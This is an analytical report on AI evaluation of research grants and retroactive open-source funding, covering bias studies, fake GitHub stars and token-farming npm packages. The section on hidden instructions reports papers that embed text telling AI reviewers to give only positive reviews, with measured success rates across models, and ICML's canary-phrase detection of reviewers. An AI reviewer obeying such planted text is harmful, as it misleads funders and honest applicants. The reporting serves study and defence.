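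La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, protects applicants against this kind of mistake. Its AI flags weak proposals, and two people then review them briefly. According to Sandström and Thelwall, the foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if the AI flags it and both people consider it weak. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that the AI flagged 122 of 714 applications in 2025. La Caixa trained the model on successful applications from earlier years, so it may undervalue a good proposal that doesn't resemble past winners.

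Any screen that refers doubtful cases needs a model whose confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) raises some doubt that models meet this requirement. Experts who predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences were right about 80% of the time on questions they had called predictable, and about 5% of the time on those they had called unpredictable. The AI models couldn't make this distinction reliably. Sorting grant applications by eligibility is an easier task, and MIT Solve found that applications with higher estimated probabilities later got better scores from people. Still, setting the cutoffs from audited decisions would be safer than setting them from a model's reported confidence.

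### Two small trials in Ethereum funding

Lighthouse Labs' *AI for grant, SPP evaluation screening* describes a trial for ENS, the Ethereum naming service. Lighthouse Labs gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a weighted rubric and ten old applications from teams seeking long-term funding. In one version, the models also checked the teams' activity on GitHub.

Of the ten applications, the models strongly recommended funding two, recommended seeking firmer commitments from five, and recommended against two. They found that none had a proper budget breakdown and that several teams claimed more engineers than their public code suggested. A busy voter could easily have missed these useful details.

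Lighthouse Labs calls the trial a backtest, but it didn't compare the recommendations with how ENS had voted or with what the funded teams later delivered. It concludes that AI can score applications consistently, but it doesn't report any repeated runs. One reply pointed out that nobody had tracked whether teams in the last funding cycle met their milestones. Without that record, ENS can't tell whether the concerns in the AI's evaluations were justified.

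Gitcoin used AI to check human reviewers' scores in part of GG24. LuukDAO (2025) reports in *GG24 Solutions Development Grants Retrospective* that human reviewers scored projects from 0 to 10 on criteria such as innovation and scalability, and an AI then scored them on the same criteria. The AI and human scores never differed by more than one point, which LuukDAO took as a sign that the human reviews were accurate. The programme awarded up to $155,000 to 19 projects.

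It is weak evidence of that, because the AI scored the applications after the humans did, and the retrospective doesn't say whether it could see their scores. Even if it couldn't, a person and an AI can both give an application a high score because it is well written. A gap of one point could also matter, because the programme required higher scores for larger grants. The projects that scored 7.3 were due to receive $12,500 each, while one that scored 8.3 was due to receive $20,000.

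### Testing scores against later results

All the results so far measure agreement with people. To find out whether a model is right, researchers have to compare its judgments with what happened afterwards.

Ding and colleagues compared AI and human rankings of proposals at Oak Ridge by counting the papers that came out of each accepted proposal. They gave each ranking a score that rises when the proposals near the top produce more papers. A random order would score about 0.5. On one instrument, the AI's ranking scored 0.48 and the human ranking 0.47. On another, they scored 0.54 and 0.51. They conclude that the AI was no worse than people at spotting proposals that would lead to papers, which is true, but neither did clearly better than chance.

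The test can't show what rejected proposals would have produced, because they never got time on the instruments, and counting papers gives a minor result the same weight as a major discovery. Still, the results suggest that a model could agree closely with expert reviewers without being any good at predicting which research will succeed.

Thelwall and colleagues object to judging proposals by their outcomes, because a sensible idea can fail through bad luck, as when a vaccine turns out to have side effects. This is a good objection for grants but a much weaker one for retroactive funding, which doesn't pay for attempts.

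Other studies test whether models can forecast research results directly. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 possible advances in AI research. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o 52.5%, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that training on past results enabled small models with 8 billion parameters to beat frontier models at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. A funder with records of how its past projects turned out could train a model the same way.

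### Tests with frontier models

No published study seems to have tested the best models of late 2026 on real research grants. Two studies from October 2026 tested recent frontier models on a related skill, choosing which experiments are worth running.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, estimated each one's chance of passing a threshold the model had set, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. This avoids the problem at Oak Ridge, where the rejected proposals left no results to check.

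The models' forecasts were more accurate than assuming the average success rate. Their rankings were less useful. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of its five more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. Three AI models judged the experiments' value, and two of them were among the six being tested, so even this test partly measures whether AIs agree with each other.

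In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found a more favourable result. They gave models and human experts eight problems in AI research and a fixed amount of computing time. The model or expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI wrote the code. The best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

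The main difference is probably feedback. Kanke's models had to rank their experiments before seeing any results, while Jaffe and Sherburn's could learn from each experiment before choosing the next. If so, current models are much better at using results than at predicting them, which would favour retroactive funding. But running one's own experiments on problems with quick, clear scores is a different task from judging what someone else's library has been worth to thousands of users.

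Kanke also cites two studies that support waiting for results. In the first, expert reviewers rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In the second, researchers carried out the ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared.

### Funders' rules and confidential applications

Thorne and colleagues report that research funders let applicants use generative AI to brainstorm, structure and edit their proposals, but forbid reviewers to use it. They argue that this will lead to worse reviews or longer waits. The number of competitive applications to UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public research funder, has nearly doubled since 2017, and their success rate has fallen from 36% to 19%.

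Despite the ban on reviewers, UK Research and Innovation supplied the applications for Thelwall and colleagues' study, and one of its councils paid for the work. Applications contain unpublished ideas and personal details, so the researchers had to work on a system with no internet access, where only the funder's staff could install software. These restrictions help explain why the study used modest models. The researchers asked for Gemma 3 27B in November 2025 and published in September 2026, by which time far more capable models were available.

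Better models might not raise the correlations by much. Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier research in which medium-sized models did nearly as well as ChatGPT at academic evaluation. Disagreement between reviewers also limits the correlations. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, then even a model whose scores exactly matched the average across many reviewers would correlate at only about 0.49 with any one reviewer.

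Open-source code, bug reports and published papers are already public, so retroactive funders are freer than grant-makers to use the strongest model available and let outsiders repeat the evaluation. They can also check a model's rankings against later events, which grant-makers can't easily do. For example, a funder could give a model only the evidence that existed in 2024, ask it to rank a few hundred libraries by value, and compare the ranking with what happened when some of those libraries broke or lost their maintainers.

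## Which valuable work automated evaluation undervalues

Work is legible when its value shows up in data or documents that an evaluator can easily read. A library with a million downloads is legible. A maintainer who fixes a security hole before anyone exploits it may do just as much good, but the attacks this prevents never happen, so an evaluator can't count them.

An automated evaluator can underpay a maintainer for four reasons. It may lack data on the work, measure it in the wrong units, treat the author's prestige as a sign of quality, or have learned what is valuable from work that was already popular. A funder needs to know which fault is responsible, because collecting more data won't fix a model that favours famous universities.

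### Missing data

Automated evaluation can undervalue work whose benefits leave little record. Maintenance and security reviews succeed when nothing breaks. A teacher's students may write good code for years without crediting the teacher. A negative result can save other researchers from repeating a failed experiment, but a researcher who drops an idea because of it won't write a paper that cites it.

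Optimism ran into this problem when it began paying apps by metrics. In its review of Round 4, it conceded that it still had to work out how to measure user interfaces, which bring people to software that somebody else owns. A year later, Optimism still called the quality of activity on its network an open research challenge. In the replies, people asked whether the programme had room for design, storytelling and teaching. One team had spent two years building software with few users and wondered whether to apply.

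Available data can also mislead. GG24's Deep Funding round required new applicants to have changed their code within the last three months, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. A finished library that needs no changes would not meet this requirement.

Negative results are lost even earlier, because few people plan for them. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for the puzzles in recent papers. Only 0.8% of the papers had a hypothesis that an expected effect would be absent, and every model proposed such hypotheses even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from a published record that already leaves out most failures.

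### The wrong unit of account

An evaluator with all the data can still undervalue a project if it scores each repository separately instead of the project as a whole. This happened to Grow the Pie in GG24's Deep Funding round, where none of its three repositories qualified. For example, if each repository scored 4 points and the cutoff were 5, the project would get nothing for work worth 12 points, while a project with 5 points in a single repository would qualify.

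The round's operators had wanted people to judge the code rather than the brand behind it, which is a sensible way to limit the influence of prestige. They now suggest that grouping a project's repositories may help, though someone would have to check which repositories belong together.

In Round 4, credit sometimes went to the wrong party. Artists who sold digital works through the platforms Zora and Sound.xyz couldn't claim the contracts behind those works, because the platforms' software had created the contracts. Optimism reports that both platforms passed some of their rewards on to artists, but whether artists received anything depended on the platforms' goodwill.

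### Prestige in place of quality

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models for prestige bias using 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Models reviewed the same paper several times with only the author's details changed. The author's university made no difference to the score in most comparisons, but when it did, the paper usually scored higher with the higher-ranked university. On papers the conference had accepted, GPT-4o mini gave a higher score with the stronger university in 15.3% of comparisons and with the weaker one in 6.2%. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints."

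The author's record mattered more. An author with 100 papers at top venues rarely scored lower than an author with none, and scored higher in 20% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model.

The effect on final decisions is fairly small. One model, QwQ-32B, accepted 21.4% of the rejected papers when it saw a strong university and 17.5% when it saw a weak one, a difference of 3.9 percentage points.

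A model's final score can hide some of its bias. Before it answers, a model assigns a probability to every possible score. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an expected score. Ministral 8B, a small model, gave the stronger university a higher final score in only 4.3% of comparisons but a higher expected score in 68.6%. Many of those differences may be tiny, since a gap of 0.01 points counted. But funders who average many runs to reduce noise will get something close to the expected score, so their averages will include the hidden bias.

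*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) changed the names and universities on 330 economics papers. Three of the four models it tested scored papers higher under the names of famous economists than without names. GPT-4o mini added 0.39 points on a six-point scale for famous men, about two thirds of the standard deviation of its scores. Papers under unknown names scored about the same as anonymous ones, but when funding comes from a fixed pool, higher scores for famous authors leave less money for everyone else.

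*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller effects in 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini about ten published papers. A less prestigious university lowered the model's scores by 1.0% when it acted as an editor and 0.6% as a reviewer. The researchers also had an OpenAI model invent CVs for the authors. It gave tenure far more often to people at prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive ones. At least some of the bias therefore seems to come from mistaken assumptions in the models.

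*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) had models score candidates in scenarios that included research grants. Publishing in *Nature* instead of an obscure journal raised a candidate's score by 1.94 points out of 10. Having MIT on the CV instead of the University of Guayaquil raised it by 0.34, and the ethnic origin of the candidate's name had no significant effect. A funder that tested only names would have found no significant bias in these models. This evidence is weaker than that from the other experiments, because the models were small and old, and Leyva-Vázquez edits the obscure journal. *Nature* is also selective, so some of the 1.94-point increase may be justified.

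Human reviewers can be far more sensitive to prestige. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* describes an experiment by Huber and colleagues, who invited 3,300 people to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known researcher:

| Name shown to reviewers | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| The Nobel laureate | 22.6% |
| None | 48.2% |
| The little-known researcher | 65.4% |

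In Howell and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini's rejection rate rose only from 6.7% to 7.2% when the university was less prestigious. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a Nobel prize is a stronger signal than a Harvard affiliation and the ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal. But they give no reason to think that prestige influences models more than it influences people.

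### Confident writing, machine-written text and novelty

Style can stand in for quality too. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR papers in a more confident style and in a more cautious one, without changing the findings. Six other models then reviewed both versions:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score |
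|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |

For 21.0% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the cautious one, and the reverse for 2.8%. It also agreed with human reviewers more than the other models did, so high agreement doesn't rule out this bias.

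Cautious wording seems to lower a paper's score more than confident wording raises it. All six models scored the cautious versions below the original papers, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. But the cautious versions had about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, and a reader could reasonably take that much hedging as a sign of weaker findings.

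The same experiment found little bias against non-native English. Versions in a native style won between 0.9 and 1.3 times as often as versions in a non-native style, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to weigh style heavily, the ratios rose to between 2.2 and 6.8, so the test could have detected a real bias. They cite preliminary evidence that human reviewers mark down non-native writing, so models may be fairer than human reviewers in this respect.

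The effect of length is less certain. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* found that scores rose with length up to about 23,000 words and then fell, but it compared different papers rather than longer and shorter versions of the same paper. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite other research which found that, in many fields, ChatGPT's scores correlate more strongly with length than experts' scores do.

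The evidence on whether automated evaluators favour machine-written text is mixed. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) compared 100 human papers with AI-written papers on the same topics. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the AI papers between 0.14 and 0.33 points higher out of 10, even though the AI had made up its experimental results. When people compared 15 of the pairs, they preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. Those pairs had the largest score gaps in favour of the AI papers, so they probably overstate how much people and the models disagree.

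In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied over 125,000 pairs of real papers and reviews and found a simpler explanation for a similar pattern. Reviewers who used AI seemed especially lenient towards papers written with AI. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, this extra leniency fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, which could be chance. AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. But leniency can only narrow the gap between a weak paper and a strong one, not reverse their order, so it can't explain why Li and colleagues' models preferred papers that people thought were worse.

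Models seem especially unreliable at judging novelty. In Bao and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated AI-written hypotheses 6.67 out of 9 for novelty on average, and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that models also preferred machine-written research questions, while experts preferred the human ones. According to *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), small changes to the set-up, such as telling the model that reviewers had found one of the ideas novel, reversed its verdict on more than half of identical pairs. The direction of the error depends on the system. In *PRISM* (2026), one AI reviewer called the work novel in 83% of its claims about novelty and another in 41%, compared with 62% for human reviewers.

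People aren't neutral about novelty either. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned reviewers to grant proposals and found that scores varied systematically with novelty. Scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues were more willing to pursue ideas that were likely to be true and resembled their own work. Retroactive funders can avoid much of this problem by asking what a result led to instead of how new it is.

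### Learning from past popularity

A model trained on past winners can score projects on what those winners have in common rather than on their value. The closest documented case in open-source funding is the model that screened applicants for GG24's Deep Funding round, which was trained only on repositories from three established groups (Argot Collective, the Dev Tools Guild and Protocol Guild). Nobody seems to have checked the projects it turned down, so this case doesn't show that it rejected good ones.

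Models that evaluate research may have learned to favour some topics over others. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score 73,489 articles from health and life science journals. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the articles that GPT-OSS-120B scored above its median and in 3.2% of those below. The figures for "questionnaire" were 1.8% and 5.3%. Thelwall warns that the virus papers may simply be better. But Gemma 3 27B favoured different topics, so at least one of the models must be biased. Human experts have also given lower scores to education and qualitative research in the UK's national assessment.

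Li and colleagues have better evidence of a topic bias, because they compared papers that had received matching scores from human reviewers. The three models scored papers about failures, risks or limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers that proposed new methods. An evaluator with this bias would underpay people for finding problems in a system.

### How an unbiased evaluator underpays obscure work

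Fixing all four faults would not be enough. An accurate evaluator that has little evidence about a project should keep its estimate close to the average for similar projects:

estimate = prior mean + reliability × (signal − prior mean)

The prior mean is the average impact that the evaluator expects before it looks at the project, and the signal is what the evidence suggests. Reliability is the share of the variation in signals that comes from real differences in impact and not from noise. With a prior mean of 2, the average estimates are:

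| True impact | Well-documented project (reliability 0.9) | Obscure project (reliability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Even an evaluator with no bias would therefore pay very different amounts for two projects with an impact of 10. Obscure projects get the right total as a group, but some of the money the best ones earned goes to the worst. This also affects what people choose to work on, because an extra unit of impact raises a developer's expected payment by 0.9 units in the well-documented field and by 0.3 in the obscure one.

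If the funder paid according to the signal alone, both projects would receive 10 on average, which satisfies the third test of fairness, equal pay for equal impact. But the payments would include all of the signal's noise, so the average squared error would be multiplied by 1/reliability, which is more than three for obscure projects. A funder has to choose between accuracy and equal pay until it has better evidence.

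An evaluator that aims for accuracy can even favour prestigious institutions. Suppose projects from famous institutions have an average impact of 4 and the rest an average of 1, and the evaluator uses these as its prior means. If two projects, one from each group, both have an impact of 10, it will score them 9.4 and 9.1 when the evidence is good, but 5.8 and 3.7 when the evidence is poor.

Some language models behave similarly, though they don't use this formula. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Gemma gave papers from all journals about the same score when it saw 1% of each paper or less, and distinguished clearly between them only after reading much more. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic used a narrower part of the rating scale than people did. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models avoid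 extreme scores for novelty.

Models may also cluster their scores around the wrong value. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated nearly every paper between 6 and 7 out of 10, regardless of quality. If a funder paid in proportion to those scores, a paper rated 7 would get only 17% more than one rated 6. Average scores also differ widely between newer models. In the style experiment, GPT-5.5's scores averaged about 3.6 and Qwen3 VL's about 8 for the same papers.

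### Reading what committees never open

AI could also reduce the bias against obscure work, because a model can read all the code of every applicant. In Round 3, Optimism's badgeholders had less than five minutes per project and tended to pick names they knew. If reading all the code raised reliability from 0.3 to 0.6, the estimate for an obscure project with an impact of 10 would rise from 4.4 to 6.8.

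Some evidence suggests that models can recognise good work without seeing a famous name. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* gave four models 1,000 economics papers without author or journal names, and all four tended to score papers from higher-ranked journals higher. But journal rank partly reflects prestige, and the models may have been responding to the polish of papers from well-funded departments. Training on expert judgments may also help. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on scientists' ratings, and it beat leading AI judges by up to 27%, though it could also have learned those scientists' preference for familiar ideas.

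Thelwall and colleagues suggest comparing a model's scores with human ones to check for bias. If the two scores for an obscure project differed widely, a committee would have a reason to examine it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this, or any other use of AI, gives obscure projects a fairer share of retroactive funding.

### Remedies and their costs

**Asking downstream users** can help because developers know which tools they couldn't do without, even when the public doesn't. Optimism had app developers rank their dependencies and called the approach promising. Four independent answers with a reliability of 0.3 each have a combined reliability of 0.63, which would raise the estimate for the obscure project from 4.4 to about 7.1. But answering takes developers' time, and many don't know which libraries their own libraries rely on. People who learned from a tutorial years ago are even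 harder to find.

**Paying for investigation.** The funder could pay someone to interview users and read the code where the evidence is thin. Suppose true impact has a standard deviation of 3 units, and an investigation raises reliability from 0.3 to 0.8. The typical change in the estimate is

3 × √(0.8 − 0.3) ≈ 2.1 units

If each unit earns $1,000, a $500 investigation typically raises or lowers the project's payment by about $2,100. At $100 per unit, the change is only $210, so the investigation isn't worth its cost.

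Deep Funding's operators want to collect more judgments on the top repositories, because the top ten receive more money than the bottom 90. This is a sensible way to reduce the amount of money misallocated, but a project that ranks low because nobody has examined it will stay there. The design also lets people pay for a jury check themselves, but this is hardest for the projects with the least money.

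A funder can **reserve a budget** for work that its evaluator undervalues. Optimism effectively did this in Season 7 when it gave developer tools their own 8 million OP, so that they didn't have to compete with apps that earn fees. A funder could do the same for teaching or security reviews, but it would have to set the amount without measurements of their impact. One badgeholder in Round 4 objected that the programme was about impact, "not rewarding the little guy." The objection would be stronger if the evaluator measured the reserved work as well as it measures other work.

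The funder could hold a lottery, investigating one in ten obscure projects at random and paying each chosen project ten times its measured impact. Every project's expected payment would then match its impact, if the investigations are accurate. But nine in ten projects would get nothing, which is hard on maintainers who need the income. Alternatively, the funder could pay every project its ordinary estimate and correct the payment only for projects it investigates. Each correction would have to be ten times the error for payments to be right on average. A project with an estimate of 4.4 and a true impact of 10 would therefore receive another 56 units if chosen. A worthless project with an estimate of 1.4 would have to return 14 units, which a retroactive funder usually has no way to collect. No retroactive funder seems to have tried either version.

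**Auditing the evaluator.** A funder can repeat the experiments above on real applications by changing only the author or the style and comparing the scores. The number of applications it needs depends on how much a model's scores vary between runs. Based on the variation that Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured, detecting a bias of 0.1 points out of 10 would take roughly 180 pairs with GPT-5.5 and 1,200 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The test is cheap to run, but it can't detect missing data or a wrong unit of account, because both versions of an application have the same gaps.

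If an audit finds a prestige bias, Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations, since earlier research found that telling a model to be fair works poorly. This may not be enough, because in their own test GPT-4o mini still identified who wrote six of the ten papers, and they had to reword titles and abstracts to prevent it. Hiding the origin of open-source code would be harder, because a model trained on public repositories may recognise go-ethereum from the code alone.

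## How applicants can game an automated evaluator

Applicants can mislead even an evaluator that treats obscure work fairly. They can exploit the rule that divides the money by using false donors on Gitcoin, splitting their entries on Optimism, or buying their own projects' tokens in Deep Funding. They can also fake the stars, downloads, transactions and documents that a formula or language model uses as evidence.

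Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. GitHub stars carry some information when developers give them for their own reasons, but if every star raises a payment, some developers will buy stars. Optimism cited the law in its *Retro Funding Season 7 Governance Process* and planned to counter gaming by revising its metrics quickly.

### Bought stars

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Its tool, StarScout, looks for accounts that star one repository and then do almost nothing else. It also looks for groups of at least 50 accounts where ten or more repositories each got stars from at least half the group within 30 days.

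StarScout flagged about 6 million stars as suspected fakes. Some went to innocent projects, because fake accounts also star famous repositories to look normal. To exclude these projects, He and colleagues kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up over 10% of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up most of the new stars. This left 18,617 repositories with fake star campaigns. Of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024, one in six had such a campaign.

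The tool found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. It's harder to establish how often it flags repositories wrongly. GitHub no longer hosts 90% of the repositories the tool flagged, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests that most were flagged correctly. But He and colleagues warn that their evidence isn't enough to justify punishing anyone, since even a 99% accurate tool would wrongly flag about 180 repositories.

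Most of the flagged repositories seem to have been short-lived traps for spreading malware. Only 229 had packages in a public registry, and most of those packages had no known dependents, so buying stars may still be rare among the libraries that funders usually pay for. He et al. found that bought stars attract little real attention. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, and with slightly fewer after two months. They conclude that buying stars doesn't work, but under a funding formula that counts stars, fake stars directly increase the payment, whether or not any real developer notices them. Optimism's Arcturus algorithm counted stars, although its eligibility rules would have kept out most empty repositories.

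### Junk packages and padded usage

Tea is a blockchain project that rewards open-source developers with tokens. In autumn 2025, security researchers at Amazon found over 150,000 packages in the npm registry that people had published to collect those tokens, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*. A security company had reported 15,000 such packages in April 2024. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* mentions an earlier count of roughly 80,000 packages from 18 accounts.

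The packages did nothing useful. Many depended on each other in circles, which inflated their apparent importance. AWS found them by combining AI with rules that flagged copied or minimal code, predictable names, circular dependencies and the file that links a package to a Tea wallet. AWS doesn't report how much money the publishers made.

If a dependency formula gives every package some starting credit, an applicant can raise a library's score by publishing empty packages that depend on it. For example, if each package starts with one point and passes half of it to the library it depends on, 1,000 empty packages give that library 500 points. If only apps with real users start with points, the empty packages have nothing to pass on. Arcturus came close to this design because it based apps' starting scores on transactions, fees and users.

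But people can fake usage too. Suppose a funder divides $500,000 a month among apps by their share of 50 million transactions, so each transaction earns about a cent. If sending one costs a tenth of a cent, an app can spend $1,000 on a million pointless transactions and collect about $9,800.

Counting network fees is safer, because faking a dollar of fees costs a dollar, but applicants can still profit if the funding pool is larger than the total fees. If a $500,000 pool is split in proportion to fees, and fees total $250,000, a small app gets back almost $2 for every dollar it spends on fake fees.

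Optimism's retention score takes the lower of two months' figures, so faking activity for only one month doesn't raise it. But an applicant can still get paid for six months of fake activity by faking seven, which raises the cost by only 17%. Optimism doesn't seem to have published an estimate of how much activity applicants faked.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden text telling AI reviewers to praise them. Ten days later, *Nature* reported independently finding 18 such papers, all related to computer science, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also counted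 18. These counts don't show how common the practice was, because the searches could find only papers in which the text was poorly hidden.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) described hidden instructions to AI reviewers as scientific misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use AI. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. ICML found a handful of cases among the papers it had already accepted. It reported the authors to its board but didn't reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and ICML judged rejection too severe. ICLR has since classified hidden instructions as misconduct too.

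Whether this manipulation still works depends heavily on the model. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, with and without a hidden instruction. They then looked at the papers that each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. The ranges below cover three sets of papers:

| Model | Low-scored papers that rose to 8 or more |
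|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 26–94% |
| Three Gemini Flash models (2025–2026) | 63–71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 25–68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0–5% |

GPT-5.4's resistance is partly due to strictness, because it initially gave at least 88% of papers less than 8. Its score rose by any amount for 7% to 13% of the low-scored papers, and some of those increases could be ordinary variation between runs. Li and colleagues tested mostly small models and none of the strongest from late 2026. Still, a model's release date is a poor guide to its safety, since one of the three Gemini models came out in May 2026, two months after GPT-5.4.

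A funder can block much hidden text by comparing what a person sees with what its software extracts, but this doesn't help when an applicant games the evaluator with visible text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, describes an experiment in which software repeatedly rewrote papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments without changing their methods, data or results. The attack succeeded 75% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. The AI reviewer also softened or dropped some criticisms of weaknesses that hadn't changed.

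In another experiment in the survey, researchers edited papers so that the evidence no longer supported the claims. The AI reviewers' scores changed no more than they did after superficial edits.

### Cheap code and more entries

AI also makes some measures less reliable even when nobody is trying to cheat. The number of commits used to be a rough measure of work because each one took a developer some effort. An AI agent can now produce hundreds overnight, and when one does, the number reflects computing budget more than effort. Download counts are also inflated if agents install packages every time they build or test something. A long, polished application no longer suggests that its author worked hard on it.

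This has increased the number of submissions in academic publishing. Wang and colleagues report that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, with much of the increase in papers that a detector rated as heavily AI-assisted. Yearly growth in submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 25% to 59%, though other causes may have contributed, since interest in machine learning was growing quickly anyway.

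The extra entries can be very weak. One automated research system produced 166 complete papers. People reviewed 140 of them, and only 11.4% averaged at least 6 on ICLR's scale. Extra entries can also repeat each other. Researchers found that 411 of 3,465 biomedical studies of one public health dataset were effectively redundant. ICML says generative AI has worsened the problem of "thinly sliced contributions", many papers with small variations on one theme. It now requires authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions, and may reject everything they submitted if they don't.

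When more projects apply, a funder can give each one less scrutiny. If staff can examine 100 projects closely and 200 apply, a cheating applicant has a 50% chance of being examined closely. If 800 apply, the chance falls to 12.5%.

### When cheating pays

Let G be what an applicant gains by cheating, q the chance that the funder detects it, and P the penalty. Cheating pays if

(1 − q)G > qP

so the penalty that just deters it is

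P = G(1 − q)/q

With a gain of $10,000 and a 5% chance of detection, P has to be $190,000. It falls to $70,000 at a 12.5% chance and to $10,000 at 50%. In the example above, growth from 200 to 800 applicants therefore multiplies the necessary penalty by seven.

A retroactive funder has almost no way to penalize cheating. It pays nothing in advance, so if it catches a cheat before paying, it usually just withholds the payment. Someone caught publishing 1,000 empty packages loses only what it cost to make them. If the funder catches cheats with probability q and pays G to those it misses, cheating is profitable on average at any q below 100%, as long as the fakes cost less than (1 − q)G.

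Withholding an award threatens applicants who have done real work. Suppose a good library has earned $40,000 honestly and could get another $10,000 by buying stars. If the funder cancels the whole award of any project it catches, the library would lose the $40,000 too, so a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Banning cheats from later rounds adds to the penalty, but only if they expect later rounds to happen and can't return under a new name. Optimism's pause made a ban much less of a threat.

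*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ICML 2026 conference caught and penalised reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. Organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling an AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person also checked every flagged review.

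They found 795 offending reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people. Of those people, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, so ICML could impose a serious penalty, and it rejected 497 papers. It could not apply this penalty to the other 108, who had no such paper. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

That accuracy made the penalty defensible. If a funder imposed a $190,000 penalty using a detector that wrongly accused 1% of honest applicants, each honest applicant would face an expected loss of $1,900 for applying. Most AI-text detectors are far too inaccurate for this. Wang and colleagues report that one detector gave its maximum AI score to 28.2% of 969 NeurIPS submissions when it processed whole documents, but confidently flagged only 12.7% when it used a shorter window. Such detectors can also be more likely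 to flag people who write in a second language.

### Comparing the defences

The table shows how much each defence could lower the necessary penalty, starting from a gain of $10,000 and a 5% chance of detection. The assumed effects are guesses, since no funder has measured them.

| Defence | Assumed effect | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
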